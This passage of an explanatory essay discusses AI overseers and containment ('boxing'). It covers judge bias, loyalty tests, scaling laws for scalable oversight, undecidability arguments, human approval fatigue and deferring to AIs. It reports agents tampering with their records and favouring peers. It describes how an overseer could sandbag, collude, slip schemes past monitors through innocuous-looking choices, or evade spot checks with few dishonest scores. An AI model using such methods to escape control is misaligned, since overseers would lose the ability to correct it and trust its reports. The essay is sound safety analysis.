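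An invented example shows why a small overall bias can still matter. Suppose a judge compares its own answers with a rival's on 100 questions, and the judge's answer is right on 80 and the rival's on the other 20. If the judge picks the right answer in 95% of the 80 cases and 60% of the 20, it chooses its own answer 84 times, only 4 more than it should. But it misses 8 of the 20 cases in which its own answer was wrong. A company employs an overseer mainly to catch cases like those 20, and if the overseen agent is a copy of the judge, the agent will tend to make the same mistakes.

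Which box would help depends on the cause of the bias. If a judge favours text because it recognises the author, the company can remove names and paraphrase the proposals. If the judge favours familiar wording, it shouldn't do the paraphrasing, since that would make every proposal sound familiar. Neither step helps with errors that come from shared gaps in knowledge, which require a different judge.

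Developers already use models to review similar models. After its incidents, Anthropic had Claude examine 9.2 million transcripts that an earlier scan had flagged. Claude found the four known incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. That is encouraging, but a reviewer that catches only 80% of such incidents would still find all four 41% of the time. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to search transcripts from an incident involving GPT-5.6 Sol agents, and it missed several cases in which agents had tampered with their records. They attribute this mostly to the complexity of the activity and partly to gaps in the data. Favouritism could cause the same misses, so the misses alone can't show whether it played a part.

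The agents' inclination to help "peers" is a more direct warning, although those agents had a common goal and an overseer need not share one with the agent it judges. A company could test its AI overseer for such loyalty by having it score the same work twice, once with no consequences and once after being told that a low score will shut down the AI that produced it. If the second score is higher, a preference for familiar wording or an error both AIs share would not explain the difference, since the work is the same. An overseer that recognises the test could give the same score both times.

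## Whether boxing still works as overseers become more capable

A company that uses a model as its overseer will eventually want a more capable one, because the agents it supervises will keep improving. People who write about AI safety have long doubted that boxing can contain increasingly capable systems. Carlsmith quotes Bostrom's prediction about a confined superintelligence: "sooner or later, it will out."

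### The case against

Bostrom was writing about confined AIs in general, but his doubts also suggest an argument about overseers. Suppose the server agent becomes so good that its proposals run to thousands of lines and the engineer can't follow them. The company replaces her with a model that can. To judge a proposal, the model has to predict the effects of each command, so it can also predict the effects of its own scores. If it has a goal other than giving good verdicts, it will use its scores to pursue that goal whenever that is its best remaining option. The people who designed its box can't follow the proposals, so they can't list everything a score might achieve. A more capable overseer will therefore find more gaps in the box, and can do more harm through each one.

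Every step here is plausible, but none is certain, and the company may need to defeat only one of them.

### Is judging easier than doing?

The company may not need an overseer as capable as the server agent, because recognising a bad plan is often easier than inventing one. A weaker overseer would also be easier to box. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how far an overseer can fall behind and still do its job. They had language models play games in which a Guard tries to stop a Houdini from getting away with something, and gave each model an Elo rating for each role. Elo ratings come from chess, and the difference between two of them predicts who will win:

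chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)),

where G and H are the two players' ratings. With equal ratings the Guard wins half the time. A Guard 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time.

The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes. They assumed that skill at a game stays flat until general ability passes some threshold, then rises in a straight line. It flattens again when more ability no longer helps, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw. A simple counting game with a known winning strategy showed roughly this pattern.

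| Game | What the Houdini tries to do | Effect of greater general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Survive as the one secret killer among five villagers | Helped both roles, but the villagers more |
| Debate | Convince a judge of an assigned answer | Helped the judge but not the debaters |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a malicious flaw in a program that the Guard inspects | Helped both roles, but the Houdini more |
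| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company in a story told by a third model | Helped the Guard but made little difference to the Houdini |

In three of the four games, extra ability helped the overseeing side more. The exception, Backdoor Code, is the game most like the server agent's work, though stronger Houdinis did better there because they produced working flaws more often, not because they hid them better. The Debate results also varied across the four question sets, and on one of them better judges did hardly any better.

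The players included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are much weaker than current models, and the Houdinis were deceptive only because they were instructed to be. Every Guard was also instructed to stop the Houdini, so the games measure what an overseer can detect, but not what it would report if it wanted the agent to succeed.

### A capable judge that sees little

A chess program can judge positions better than any person, but it has no information about the world beyond the board, so its skill gives it no way to plan an escape. A company could look for similarly narrow overseers, such as one model that checks only whether a command changes permissions and another that checks only whether it deletes records. The company could also keep information about its own network out of the training data, or remove that information from the finished model, a process researchers call "unlearning".

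Carlsmith thinks such measures matter a great deal for AI systems below superintelligence, but a model may still acquire the missing knowledge by generalising from other skills or inferring it from other data. An overseer that reads a thousand proposals about the company's servers could learn a lot about the network, unless the company also limits the overseer's memory.

The company would have to test what the overseer knows, but the overseer might deliberately do badly to hide its abilities, which researchers call "sandbagging". One way to check for this is to predict how well the overseer should do from its size, training data and other abilities. A result far below the prediction would be suspicious.

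However, narrow overseers can miss dangerous plans. The earlier example of Friday's audit showed how a plan can look harmless to everyone who sees only part of it. To catch such a plan, some overseer has to understand the whole, and an overseer that can find the hidden danger can also find opportunities for itself. A superintelligence can't be narrow, because the word means a system far better than people at every cognitive task.

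### Overseers with modest wants

An imperfect box is much more useful if the overseer wants little more than it can get through honest work. Carlsmith calls a motive "resource-satiable" if a small amount of resources mostly satisfies it. Suppose an overseer values the company's reward for honest work at 10 and control of the whole company at 12, and gets nothing if it tries to seize control and fails. It will try only if it thinks its chance of success is above 10/12, or 83%. If it values control at 1,000, a chance of just over 1% is enough. Even when the threshold is 83%, a very capable overseer might eventually have a good enough chance of success to try.

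It also helps if the overseer has only short-term aims. Many tasks don't require long-term ones, and an overseer that cares only about the current review has little to gain from a scheme that takes months.

Rewarding an overseer for cooperating is difficult when nobody knows what it wants. Carlsmith suggests saving a copy of the model and rewarding it later, when better tools can reveal its motives. The overseer also has to believe the offer, and people have already made false offers to AIs. If another AI, such as the server agent, wants the overseer's help, each side could keep raising its offer to beat the other's. Limits on contact would make it harder for the server agent to make offers, but a reward that gives the overseer new freedoms could weaken the box. Carlsmith is much more wary of using threats, both on moral grounds and because threats between powerful agents could end terribly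 for everyone.

The overseer's job also makes bad motives easier to detect, a point Carlsmith takes from Buck Shlegeris. An agent planning an attack can ignore 999 good opportunities and use the thousandth, so testers who offer it a few fake opportunities will probably see nothing. An overseer that wants attacks to succeed can't wait in the same way, because it would have to report most of them, which would defeat its purpose. Testers who show it realistic fake attacks should catch it quite soon, unless it can tell which ones are fake.

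### Strategies that nobody foresees

If a capable overseer does want more power, its designers have to work out how it might gain that power. Carlsmith thinks the main obstacle is what he calls superhuman strategies, which people either couldn't have come up with or can't recognise as a problem while an AI is carrying them out.

Suppose the overseer finds that running two clean-up jobs in a certain order makes a password file readable for one second. The designers wouldn't have thought to forbid that order, but a monitor could still stop this strategy, because an engineer who saw the jobs run that way would understand the danger at once. Now suppose that over several months the overseer slightly favours plans that use a certain software library, because it has found a flaw there that nobody else knows about. Neither the box nor the monitor would help, because there is a good reason for each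 choice and an engineer could read the complete record without noticing anything wrong.

Designers can fail to box even an overseer no cleverer than they are. In an example that Carlsmith credits to a discussion with Owen Cotton-Barratt, one skilled robber guards a painting and an equally skilled one wants to steal it. The guard may realise that there are countless ways to take it, most of which look innocent until it is too late. The guard has to block all of them, because any one would be enough for the thief.

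A more capable overseer can also evade spot checks by carrying out a scheme with fewer dishonest scores. If a reviewer examines one score in 1,000 at random, the chance of seeing at least one dishonest score is 63% when the scheme takes 1,000 of them, but only 0.5% when it takes five.

A finite list of outputs doesn't have this weakness, because it stays the same length however clever the overseer becomes. But a score does harm if it releases a harmful plan, and the designers can't judge a plan that only the overseer understands. They could accept only plans that people understand, but would then lose much of the benefit of a more capable agent.

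### Who checks the box?

Carlsmith concludes that securely restricting a superintelligence would take superhuman work, either to anticipate its strategies and block them in advance or to recognise them in progress. Weaker or more specialised AIs might do this work in combination, perhaps with human help, but somebody has to be able to trust the result. If the helpers might be scheming too, the original problem returns "at the meta-level", because the superintelligence could collude with them in ways that people can't detect. He calls relying on such helpers "extremely dicey".

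Using another model to check an overseer's box leads to a regress. Suppose a company boxes one overseer and asks a second model to look for gaps in the box. The second model is now judging the first, so it is also an overseer and needs to be about as capable. If the company can't trust the second model's motives, that model needs a box too, and a third model to check that box. Adding models doesn't help unless the company has good reason to trust one of them or people can check one themselves.

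Engels and colleagues study what they call nested scalable oversight, in which a trusted weak model oversees a slightly stronger one. If that works, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees the next. Every step must succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step.

Their formula shows both the appeal and the limits of the idea. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an agent of equal general ability, and so wins 91% of the time. Suppose also that the target agent is 800 points more capable than the best trusted overseer, and that each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. The company can divide the 800-point gap into equal steps.

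| Number of steps | Chance of success at each step | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

Four steps are much better than one, but they still fail two times out of three, and eight are worse than four. If the overseer has no advantage at equal ability, one step is best, because each additional step adds another chance to fail.

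Engels and colleagues estimate the success rate for the four real games when the target is 400 points above the starting overseer and the number of steps is optimal. Debate has the highest rate, 51.7%, but only because a judge who guesses is right half the time. The rates are 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. They fall as the gap grows.

Engels and colleagues extrapolated these figures from tests of single steps, assuming that the trends continue, the steps are independent, and a model that has passed through oversight becomes trustworthy. If the models share a flaw, several steps could fail together. The same flaw might also make a later overseer side with the agent, which no Guard in the games had any reason to do.

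Engels and colleagues point out that if a company takes such a gamble at regular intervals, its chance of keeping control shrinks exponentially. With a 10% risk of losing control in each generation of models, that chance would be below one half after seven generations.

Carlsmith therefore thinks option control is most useful for roughly human-level AIs. Their strategies are more limited, and if people can detect all of them, the problem of superhuman strategies doesn't arise. He hopes for AIs that can't disempower humanity, given the precautions in place, but can still speed up safety research. A boxed overseer at this level could help developers learn how to give its successors better motives. But AI abilities are uneven, so a model that plans no better than a person might still find a software flaw that no person would.

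### What computability theory rules out

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that total containment is mathematically impossible. Suppose a program, Harm, could always correctly determine whether running any given program on any given input will harm people. For any program T, we could write a new program that first runs T in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program harms people only if T finishes, so we could use Harm to determine whether T ever finishes. But Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can determine this correctly for every T, so Harm can't exist.

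Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program, and conclude that no algorithm can solve the problem of containing it in every case.

The proof leaves many particular cases open. In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement, but Pythagoras's theorem still has a proof. Engineers could also design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, though CSER warns that its behaviour might still be very hard to predict in practice. Alfonseca told the technology site Synced (2021) that a superintelligence "can be controlled in some cases, but not all". *Superintelligence cannot be contained* also acknowledges that approximate methods might make the error rate as small as anyone likes, though never zero.

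The result also depends on a strict definition of containment, in which a control strategy must stop the AI whenever it would do harm and allow it to act otherwise. A company can accept a looser standard and stop any program that runs for more than an hour and reject any plan that it can't show to be safe. This will block some harmless plans, but the theorem doesn't imply that a harmful one must get through. A filter that passes only whole numbers from 0 to 100 doesn't need to predict anything about the overseer that sends them.

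In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) questions whether containment is undecidable. Rice's theorem, which generalises Turing's result, covers only properties that depend entirely on a program's inputs and outputs, and Fox thinks containment also depends on how the program works. For example, a program might write a secret to its memory, where an observer could read it, then erase it and give a harmless answer. Fox still suspects that containment is undecidable, partly because Yudkowsky persuaded people to release him in role-plays. The role-plays are weak support for this, since they show that people can give in to persuasion, not whether a procedure for checking programs could exist.

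Another approach, proposed by Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, is to build AIs only from operations already proven to be aligned, and to require them always to finish in a limited number of steps. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that such a proof covers only the system's current form. If the system can rewrite itself, no algorithm can determine in general whether it will still be safe afterwards. He adds that supervision by a second AI wouldn't solve the problem, because any supervisor able to audit a general AI would also have to be general, and equally hard to certify.

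This states the regress of overseers mathematically, but it is again a result about all possible systems. Gumbau Mezquita also counts a system as narrow once its behaviour has stopped evolving, so even a very capable model counts as narrow if nobody updates it and it can't change itself. A company could avoid the problem of self-modification by freezing its overseer. It would still have to show that the frozen model is safe, and that may be impractical for anything as large as a modern language model.

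### Human overseers who lose their grip

The engineer's abilities don't grow with each new model, and may even decline. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". AI agents produce plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and ask for permission so often that people stop paying attention to what they approve ("approval fatigue"). Experienced programmers start to assume that an agent will follow its plan, and that code is correct if it passes its tests.

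Mitchell and colleagues connect this to what Lisanne Bainbridge called an "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a machine does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, so she is least prepared when the machine fails and she has to take over. The harm could also spread if developers train the next agent on approvals that nobody thought about, since that agent may learn that careless work is acceptable.

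This position paper draws on studies of several kinds of automation and on programmers' own accounts, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is. It recommends deliberate pauses before important decisions, interfaces that help reviewers regain their understanding of what the agent is doing, job rotation, and ways for reviewers to keep practising the underlying work.

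Loss of skill matters most for a boxed engineer. If she may only enter scores, she never repairs a server herself, and after a few years she may no longer know what a good repair looks like. She could still give any of the 101 scores, but they would be less informative. Her employer might then replace her with a model, and would have to decide how far to trust it.

### Relying on the overseer's motives

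*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, by the AI-safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses what to do when restrictions no longer work. Redwood expects that control will become infeasible once AIs are capable enough, and that developers who refuse to rely on them will fall behind. Redwood uses "deferring" to mean letting AIs do almost all the work of developing their successors, managing other risks and making strategic decisions.

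Deference can be partial. The company might accept a model's verdicts on disk space while people continue to decide who gets administrator access. With full deference, the company relies on the AI for everything and could no longer stop it if it turned out to be hostile.

Deferring to AIs requires that they aren't scheming and that they do good work even when nobody can check it, such as when they decide whether the next model is safe. Redwood Research recommends deferring only to AIs slightly above the minimum ability needed, and probably not to any that are qualitatively more capable than the best human experts. AIs within these limits might still work more than 30 times as fast as people. More capable AIs would be more likely to scheme, harder to align and better able to seize power. This advice also favours keeping the overseer boxed for as long as possible, because a box is most likely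 to hold an overseer at the minimum level if its motives turn out to be bad.

The hope is that the first AIs don't have to be perfect, because if they are trustworthy and wise enough, they will make their successors more so. The post calls this condition a "Basin of Good Deference". It puts the chance of success from a good starting point above 90%, even with only about a month's lead over outside dangers, but this is a personal estimate with no experiments behind it. The post also mostly assumes that scheming has already been ruled out, though it describes doing so as a large part of the difficulty.

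That assumption is the hardest one for the company to justify. Good conduct inside an effective box is weak evidence of good motives, as the earlier example of a clean year showed. Better evidence would come from realistic fake attacks and from tools that show how the model reaches its verdicts. Redwood Research mostly considers developers who have to make this decision in a rush, and would much prefer that they get more time first.
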